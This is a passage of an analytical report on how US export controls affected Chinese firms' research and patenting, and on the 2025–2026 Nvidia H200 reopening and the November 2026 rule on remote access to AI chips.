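The ban did affect Tianhe-2, the computer that ranked first from 2013 until TaihuLight overtook it. Its operators had planned to upgrade it in 2015 with newer Intel chips. They switched to accelerators designed in China, and the upgraded machine did not appear in the ranking until June 2018.

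## What studies of Chinese firms found

The effects of denying technology are easier to test across many companies than in a single case like the Intel ban on one supercomputer. The United States cut off some Chinese firms and left thousands of similar ones alone, so economists can compare the two groups. Their results conflict. Firms that lost access to American goods under a 2007 rule did more research and filed more patents. Studies of firms on the Entity List have variously found more patents, fewer patents and no change in research spending.

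### How these studies build a comparison group

Most of them use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a ban hits one group of firms and spares another:

| Average research spending | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms the ban hit | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Firms it spared | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2 |

Spending rose by 6 at the affected firms and by 4 at the spared firms. The rise at the spared firms is an estimate of how much the affected firms' spending would have risen without the ban, which leaves 2 as the estimated effect of the ban.

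The method assumes that, without the ban, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends in the years before the ban. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something else could still have affected only one group at the same time as the ban.

Good comparison firms are hard to find because the US government does not choose its targets at random. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, calculate that more productive firms and firms with larger state subsidies were more likely to be put on the Entity List. Such firms might have outperformed others even without sanctions. Researchers therefore often pair each affected firm with an unaffected one that was similar beforehand, for example in size or number of patents.

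Another difficulty is that the United States adds firms to the list every year. A firm added in 2019 is a poor comparison for one added in 2021, because the earlier firm is still adjusting to its own cut-off. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) avoids this problem by using a newer version of the method, which compares each year's additions only with firms that are not on the list at that point.

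### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

The best evidence that export controls can spur research comes from Liu and colleagues. In July 2006 the US government published a draft rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. American exporters would need a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. The draft covered 77 product groups. After public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped 18, and the final rule of June 2007 applied to the other 59.

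The 59 groups included machine tools, jet engines, computers and telecoms equipment. The 18 groups left out included textile machinery and voltage meters. The researchers compare Chinese firms that had imported products in any of the 59 groups before 2007 with firms that had imported only products in the other 18. Their sample covers about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013.

The rule did not apply to civilian buyers, but many American exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they avoided the trade altogether.

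| Outcome | Change at affected firms, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from anywhere, by value | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
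| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

The affected firms did not replace the lost American goods with more imports from other countries. Their total imports of controlled goods fell by less than their American imports because they had already been buying some of these goods elsewhere. They did more research even as their sales fell slightly, though chance could plausibly explain the fall in sales. They also filed more patents unrelated to the controlled goods, so they were not simply copying what they could no longer buy.

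Private firms account for the overall rise. That fits the idea that denial mainly changes what companies want, because the state already wanted independence. The sample contains too few state-owned firms to show how they reacted.

The 49.1% figure is inexact because it depends partly on the unit used to measure research spending. In an average year before 2007, only 32% of the firms reported any research, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Liu and colleagues therefore use a scale that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros. On this scale, a firm's first research budget counts as a bigger jump when measured in yuan than in thousands of yuan. A more reliable result is that the rule made firms 3.6 percentage points more likely to do any research. Patents also rose from a low base, by roughly one extra application a year for every ten firms.

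The researchers ran two checks with different comparison groups, and each weakened a different result. When they matched every affected firm with a similar one, patents still rose clearly, but the rise in research spending was too small to distinguish from chance. When they instead gave more weight to comparison firms whose earlier path resembled that of the affected firms, research spending rose clearly but total patents did not, which the researchers attributed to a much smaller sample. The rise in patents related to the controlled goods held in both checks, so it deserves more confidence than the headline figure for research spending.

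State funding could also have been a cause. China's long-term science plan dates from 2006, and government money for industries that use machine tools or telecoms equipment may have arrived in the same years as the rule.

### A 361% rise at domestic suppliers

Chinese companies that made the controlled goods and sold them to affected firms increased their related patents by 361%, the largest figure in the study. That is an extra 0.07 patents per supplier a year, or about 95 a year across the 1,321 suppliers in the affected group. Neither their research spending nor their total number of patents rose by a detectable amount.

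The direction of this result agrees with CSIS's account of localisation, in which the risk of a ban brings domestic suppliers customers. But two features of the comparison make the size of the effect doubtful:

- The researchers identified suppliers from tax invoices, which only exist from 2014. A company that invented a substitute in 2010, and won customers with it, counts as one of their suppliers for the whole period.
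- The affected suppliers make controlled goods, while the comparison suppliers make other things. Chinese patenting was booming, and a maker of machine tools would have filed more machine-tool patents than a maker of voltage meters with or without the American rule.

Liu and colleagues leave open whether any of this extra activity lasted, made the firms more productive, or led to real technological upgrading.

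### Patents at firms on the Entity List

Unlike the 2007 rule, the Entity List names individual firms and restricts nearly everything American that they might buy. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), finds that being listed reduced patenting. It matches each Chinese firm added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with an unlisted firm in the same sector whose patenting had followed a similar path.

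After being added to the list, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than their matches. The fall was 14.0% when adjusted for quality. Each patent's quality was measured as the number of times later patents cited it in its first three years, divided by the average for patents of the same year, technology and patent office. This suggests that the firms' inventions became fewer and somewhat less useful to other inventors.

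The whole decline in patenting came from firms that had worked with inventors in the United States. Firms without such partners filed no fewer patents, and by some measures filed more. After being put on the list, firms named fewer American inventors on each patent and more from richer Asian economies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The list covers know-how as well as goods, so an American engineer may need a licence to share certain technical information with a listed firm. Losing these partners seems to have hurt more than losing American goods. India's rocket project also went slowly after it lost most of the foreign help India had expected.

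Part of the decline may instead be due to the US Justice Department's "China Initiative", a programme against espionage and trade-secret theft. It began in 2018 and discouraged scientists from working with Chinese partners. The study controls for policies that affected a whole sector in a given year, but it can't fully separate the two causes if the programme most affected firms with American partners.

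Patenting fell less at firms with the most earlier patents in their industry and at firms in sectors where China was already close to the United States.

Other researchers report the opposite. In *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) find that being added to the list significantly raised patent applications and research input at companies traded on mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng report more innovation at Entity List firms and at their Chinese suppliers and competitors. State-owned companies led the increase.

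Hayakawa and Yang describe three more studies, all from 2024. Anwar and colleagues (using data from 1997 to 2021) and Shen and colleagues (2007 to 2020) found that firms on the list filed more patents or spent more on research relative to their assets. Hu and colleagues (2013 to 2022) found higher research spending relative to assets, but little or no change in patents.

More studies therefore find an increase than a decrease. But several of them use overlapping groups of publicly traded companies and the same American list, so they are not independent tests, and the support is weaker than the count suggests.

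### Research spending and state support

Hayakawa and Yang suspect that some of these increases occurred only because firms' assets fell. Many studies measure research effort as research spending divided by a firm's assets. A firm that spends 5 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million has a ratio of 5%. If its assets fall to 94 million after it is added to the list, the ratio rises to 5.3% even though its research spending is the same.

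They therefore measure the two separately, for publicly traded manufacturing and information technology companies from 2015 to 2022. When a company joined the list, its assets fell by about 6% compared with similar companies, and its research spending did not clearly change. The plausible effects on research spending in the first year range from a fall of about 12% to a rise of 3%, so they would probably have detected a jump like the one after the 2007 rule. The fall in assets is less certain, because it disappears when they use a second method.

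State support rose by around 23% for companies on the list, though the increase was clear only in the first year. The extra support went mainly to companies facing a presumption of denial, under which American officials normally refuse export licences. Companies whose licence applications were judged case by case received no clear increase in support, but they built up their inventories by about 15%, probably to prepare for stricter treatment.

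The state was therefore giving the firms more money while their total research spending stayed the same. Some of the subsidy may have replaced the firms' own research spending or covered losses outside research. Measured by subsidies alone, this would look like a large increase in national effort.

Huawei, which does not trade on a stock exchange, is absent from this sample. It spent 59.6 billion yuan on research in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. Its spending kept growing after the United States added it to the Entity List in 2019, but growth slowed from about 19% a year between 2015 and 2018 to about 12% a year between 2018 and 2022. The share of revenue that Huawei spent on research rose sharply after 2020, partly because the sanctions had cut its sales.

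### Revenue, staff and assets

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, measure how much business these firms lost, using company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and including privately held firms. Over the five years after a firm joined the list, its revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, its employment 33% lower and its total assets 36% lower. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only firms that joined before 2020.

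The firms did not seem more likely to run out of money, judging by the share of their assets not funded by debt. The researchers started with 1,227 Chinese names on the list and had enough data for 149. A firm needed three years of accounts after joining the list to qualify, so any that collapsed within two years are missing, which makes the finding less reassuring.

The losses may also look larger than they were. A listed Chinese company can move contracts and staff to a sister company that is not on the list, or set up a new one, so the listed firm shrinks while the group keeps working. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe this systematically.

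Such moves could help explain why Hayakawa and Yang found no clear change in revenue. If a corporate group was on the list, they counted all its publicly traded members as sanctioned, including those the list did not name. A contract that moved from one member to another might therefore not affect their results, though it would count as a loss in the MITRE study. They also measured mainly the first year, when losses were smaller.

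American suppliers lost business too. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate that affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and also find that their profits and employment fell. Their Chinese customers formed new relationships with Chinese and other non-American suppliers, according to the MITRE researchers' summary of the paper. If American toolmakers or chip designers respond by cutting research, the technological gap between the two countries could narrow even if China advances no faster.

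### Why the findings differ

| Study | Restriction | Effort and resources | Output | Frontier capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods | Research spending +49.1%, capital −5.7% | Patents +41.3%, sales −3.4% | Not measured |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–19 | Not measured | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality | Not measured |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2018–22 | Research spending unchanged, state support about +23% | Revenue unchanged | Not measured |
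| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List, 2017–22 | Research input up | Patents up | Not measured |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, 2012–24 | Employment −33%, assets −36% | Revenue −58% | Not measured |

The type of restriction probably explains much of the difference between the findings on the 2007 rule and the World Bank's. A firm that could no longer import an American machine tool in 2008 could still buy some machine tools from other countries, sell its products abroad and work with American engineers. The rule gave it a new reason to do research and left it most of the means to do so. A firm added to the Entity List has the same reason to do research but loses more of the means.

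The studies also count different patents at different firms. Liu and colleagues include utility models, which protect smaller technical improvements, and firms that had never filed a patent before. Cao and colleagues leave out utility models and study only firms that had filed patents in at least three years. Both results could be right if denial pushes many firms to file their first patents but damages the work of experienced firms with foreign partners. Utility models can't be the whole explanation, though, because the number of full invention patents eventually granted also rose after 2007.

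The period a study covers matters because the US government changed how it used the list. It added only 42 Chinese organisations between 1997 and 2010, according to Hayakawa and Yang, compared with 148 in 2020 alone. A study that starts in 1997 mixes early cases, many of them about weapons, with later ones aimed at China's technology industry as a whole.

None of this explains why Zhang and colleagues disagree with Hayakawa and Yang. Both studies cover publicly traded companies over almost the same years. Matching doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Hayakawa and Yang also ran a simple comparison without matching and still found no clear change. The two studies may count different firms as sanctioned. The effect of the Entity List on research spending remains an open question.

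### What patents miss

Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patents a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, according to Cao and colleagues. China did become much better at inventing, but companies also file patents to block competitors or to trade in disputes. Work that Hayakawa and Yang cite found this especially common among Chinese makers of telecoms equipment and computers between 2007 and 2011. Those years came just after the 2007 rule, and both products were on the controlled list, so this kind of filing could be mistaken for a response to the rule. It is unlikely to explain all of the increase, because patents still rose when Liu and colleagues allowed for separate trends in each industry.

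A fall in patents can also mislead, because a firm may file fewer patents while inventing as much as before. A firm that loses its foreign customers has less reason to protect its inventions abroad, and Cao and colleagues found that foreign filings dropped significantly. Firms under American scrutiny may also prefer to keep an invention secret, since a patent application would make their capabilities public.

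Patents are an especially poor measure of AI capability. DeepSeek published its methods for saving compute, and a patent count would mostly miss them. In chipmaking, a patent usually covers one part or one step. Langdao Silex could patent every improvement to its light source and China would still lack a working EUV machine, because the mirrors, lasers and other parts also have to work, and work together. Counting citations doesn't solve this, because citations reflect how useful an invention was to later inventors, not how good a chip or model is.

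### From firms to the country

Even a perfect study of firms would not reveal what the controls did to China as a whole. Suppose that firms hit by a ban hire engineers away from the comparison firms:

| Engineers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At affected firms | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| At comparison firms | 1,000 | 900 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Difference-in-differences gives an effect of +200, or 20% of the affected firms' original staff, yet the country has no more engineers than before.

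Something similar seems to have happened in Russia. Albertson and colleagues describe work by the economist Dzhamilya Nigmatulina on the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. The government compensated sanctioned firms with subsidies, contracts and loans. Their revenue and capital grew, while other Russian firms found it harder to borrow. The extra support that Chinese firms received after they were added to the Entity List also used resources that could have gone elsewhere.

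The method can also miss a national effect. If American pressure led every Chinese firm to do 20% more research, affected and comparison firms would show the same increase, and the estimated effect would be zero. Hayakawa and Yang mention this as one possible reason for their result.

The effects extend beyond the firms that the United States targets. Cao and colleagues find that unlisted Chinese firms in the same technological fields also filed fewer patents, as did firms in fields that build on those technologies. Firms in fields that supply ideas to the restricted ones filed slightly more. An estimate of the national effect would have to include all these gains and losses, since a small loss spread over thousands of firms could outweigh a large gain at a few hundred.

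It would also have to give large firms more weight. An average across firms counts a small importer of machine tools as much as any giant in the sample, but in 2022 Huawei alone spent about 21 times as much on research as the combined total Chinese brokers calculated for 14 toolmakers.

The title *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) skips these steps. The study of the 2007 rule, which Jaya Wen co-wrote, found that affected firms did more research than similar firms. That is evidence of additional effort at those firms, but it doesn't show how much each yuan of their research achieved, which the effort–conversion model also needs, and it can't establish that the rule caused a surge across China.

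The country-wide rules of October 2022 matter most for AI but are the hardest to study this way, because they applied to every Chinese firm. Researchers could still compare firms that needed restricted chips with firms that used chips just below the thresholds. That comparison would estimate how much harder the rules hit some firms than others, but not any effect the two groups shared.

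## What happened when chip sales were reopened and access was then tightened

Changes to the controls offer evidence about their effect on China as a whole, which studies of individual firms can't provide. From the summer of 2025, the US government let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China again, and in November 2026 it made renting American chips abroad much harder for Chinese companies.

### Three predictions

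What should happen to Chinese effort when a denial ends depends on what was driving it:

- Reaction: China tries harder because a rival denies it technology, so its effort should fall when the denial ends.
- Settled strategy: China had already decided to build its own chip industry, so its effort should continue.
- Lasting change: the denial convinced China that it could never again rely on foreign suppliers. Its effort should continue, although the denial caused it.

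Suppose that a country's yearly spending on chips rises from $10 billion to $15 billion during a denial. The hypotheses then imply the following, in billions of dollars:

| | Before the denial | During it | After it ends | In the final year, had there been no denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Settled strategy | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Lasting change | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

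Settled strategy and lasting change differ only in the last column, which nobody can observe.

Even if national effort is a reaction to denial, it should fall only if people believe the denial is over. A company that expects a new ban next year has almost as much reason to keep a Chinese supplier as a company that faces a ban today.

### The H20 and the H200

American officials seem to have hoped for a fall in effort. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded that selling China the H200, while keeping back Nvidia's newer chips, could slow its push for independence. The reopening went as follows:

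- Summer 2025: Washington allowed sales of the H20 again. By August, both governments were examining the chip over security concerns, according to CNA's *Tencent says US AI chip import situation unclear as governments negotiate*.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).
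- 9 December 2025: the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were discussing how to permit only limited access to the H200, according to Newsmax's *China to Limit Access to Nvidia's H200 Chips Despite Trump Export Approval* (2025). One proposal that month would have made companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200.
- 15 January 2026: the US rule that reopened H200 sales appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.
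- July 2026: The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models.
- November 2026: Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries the report.
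- 17 November 2026: Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) reports that the H20 chip brought in only about $50 million in Nvidia's third quarter of 2025. Sales could have been low because China discouraged purchases, American licensing was slow or buyers had little interest in a weak chip, which makes the episode hard to interpret.

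The H200 is more informative because it was a better chip and Chinese companies plainly wanted it. By the end of October 2026, an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. By the measure in US rules, an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would therefore have about two thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

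The size of that stockpile is uncertain because the figure comes from two unnamed people. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, so most of them can't have been sold in that quarter. Nvidia may have sold them earlier, or they may still have been waiting for a buyer.

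### What Beijing's refusal rules out

Chinese officials held up imports of the H200. If China's effort had been only a reaction to the restrictions in force, they should have let the chips in and eased their pressure to buy Chinese. CSIS writes that Beijing was encouraging companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned a cap on imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia's halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

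This is good evidence against the reaction hypothesis in its simplest form. But the offer reopened trade only to a limited extent, and its terms gave China little reason to depend on it. Total shipments of a chip to China could be no more than half of what American customers had received (Federal Register, 2026). That limit would stop growing as American customers moved to newer chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits, and Washington could withdraw the licences. Beijing may have kept up its effort because it expected another ban, and a reopening that it trusted might have had a different result.

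Officials may also have had other motives for holding up the chips. A Reuters report carried by Newsmax describes the pressure on Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia as retaliation for American restrictions. Refusing chips they would otherwise accept could also have helped officials seek a concession in trade talks, and their security concerns about the H20 may have been sincere.

Chinese companies behaved differently from their government. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. This suggests that they had not permanently given up on American suppliers. Self-reliance may therefore be a fixed policy for the government but still a reaction to shortages for much of the industry.

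Tencent's capital spending rose during the reopening, from 19.1 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025 to 81.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the AI boom could explain the increase, and the total includes both foreign and Chinese chips.

### Settled strategy or lasting change?

Beijing's refusal can't show whether it would have held up the same chips if the United States had never imposed restrictions. CSIS quotes a remark that "escaping this chokehold" became more important than temporary advances after US controls had constrained China. This supports the view that the controls caused a lasting change, but a leader whose strategy was already settled would also find it convenient to say.

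Beijing's treatment of foreign chips before 2018 is better evidence of whether it always meant to restrict foreign AI chips. It pressed companies to buy Chinese chips but still let them import most of what they used. Even in 2021, China provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue. If officials had always planned restrictions, they were slow to start. But China had few AI chips of its own then, so a government with a settled strategy might have waited until it had domestic chips to protect.

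Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two hypotheses:

- Records of the emergency meetings that Chinese officials held on the H200 in December 2025. Arguments about another American ban would support lasting change, while arguments about market-share targets from 2015 would support a settled strategy.
- Plans from before 2018 that set out when imports should stop. A schedule that officials later followed would be strong evidence of a settled strategy.
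- Beijing's treatment of comparable foreign products that nobody has threatened to withhold. If it restricts those too once Chinese versions are good enough, the US controls are a less likely cause.
- Its treatment of suppliers from different countries. A preference for non-American products would point to American policy, as it does in the case of Chinese factories that favoured Japanese tools.

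A long reopening that Chinese buyers trusted would show whether effort still depended on fear of another ban, but it would not help decide between these two hypotheses, because both predict that effort would continue. The actual reopening lasted less than a year, from the January rule to Nvidia's halt.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on rented computing power, which took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if their data centre starts to give Chinese clients access to more than that amount.

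The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the cluster achieves 40% of that, 750 chips could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in a little over four months. Training Grok 3, the much larger American model from early 2025, would take about 37 years. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments and small models without a licence. It might also rent below the limit at several unconnected data centres, but chips that can't exchange results quickly are of little use for a single training run.

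The rule also covers operators that use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

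Renting computing power had been a large gap in the controls. The bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Most Chinese companies probably expected Washington to close this gap. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, according to Global Times, and National Law Review calls the November rule "long-awaited". Chinese companies were already scrambling for computing capacity abroad before the rule appeared, according to The Straits Times. A study that compared their behaviour before and after 16 November would miss anything they had already done in anticipation of the rule.

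Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute. If the firms lost all of it, they would have to get 43% more out of what remained to make up the loss. They could lose even more in future growth. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to grow in 2027 by about twice Huawei's estimated total output of computing power in 2026.

Some effects were immediate. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia.

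### More demand for Chinese chips, slower progress in AI

Tencent expected the rule to delay its next model. On 18 November its president, Martin Lau, said that the restrictions would probably also speed up the development of Chinese chips over the longer run, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Tencent expected little damage to its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

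Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a similar forecast a day later. The company might lower its capital spending and its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會* (2026). Wu expected compute in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028. He expected cloud revenue growth of 30 to 45% in the next financial year, before recovering to more than 50% in 2028. He also said that Alibaba would train its models mainly on its own chips in 2027 and 2028, so the company could spend less on AI in total while using more Chinese chips.

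These statements are some evidence that the rule affected how quickly companies switched, since Lau expected it to make a difference. But Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on its own chips when Wu spoke, three days after the bureau released the rule. It must have chosen them before the rule came out, perhaps because it expected the rule or because Beijing was holding back the H200s.

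New orders won't produce many chips quickly. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told The Straits Times that SMIC was already running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. He thought Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would cope best because they had invested early in data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, might have to rent computing power from those rivals.

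Ho expected new models to appear significantly more slowly. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited a late November report by the American broadcaster CNBC that the gap between the leading American and Chinese models could widen through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time". Global Times has little reason to advertise a Chinese weakness, which makes the admission more credible, but it is still only a forecast.

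Investors also expected chip suppliers and AI companies to fare differently. Shares in Tencent and other Chinese cloud companies fell on 17 November, the day after the announcement. By the end of the month, shares in Chinese chip suppliers were rising sharply. Three of them, a maker of packaging materials, a maker of lithography equipment and a chip packager, each rose by the daily limit of 20% on 30 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

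Those jumps came two weeks after the rule, so the rule may not have been their main cause. The day before the jumps, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had threatened tighter controls. Investors also expected Huawei's monthly capacity for its newest AI chips to rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000, or even several hundred thousand.

A chipmaker's share price can rise without an increase in chip production. Suppose a company makes 100,000 chips a year for $8,000 each and sells them for $10,000. If a foreign competitor disappears and the chip price rises to $12,000, the company's annual profit doubles from $200 million to $400 million even though it makes no more chips, and its customers get less compute for their money.

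### What a few weeks can show

Within about two weeks of the rule, expected demand for Chinese chips had risen and expected progress in Chinese AI had fallen. Actual chip output and the ability of Chinese models could not have responded much by then, because a factory takes years to build and developers had trained the models released that autumn on chips they could use before the rule.

The rule had not taken full effect either. Data centres that already served Chinese clients above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. How much compute Chinese firms lose will depend on how many licences Washington grants and how well it enforces the rule.

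If the gap between American and Chinese models widens in 2027, researchers will struggle to say how much of the change was due to the November rule, because several other things changed at around the same time. The day after the announcement, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. American AI companies were also trying to prevent distillation by Chinese developers. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, described the chip rules and the limits on distillation together as a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times. China's Commerce Ministry has promised countermeasures, so any new Chinese limits on imports could be retaliation as well as a sign of commitment to self-reliance.
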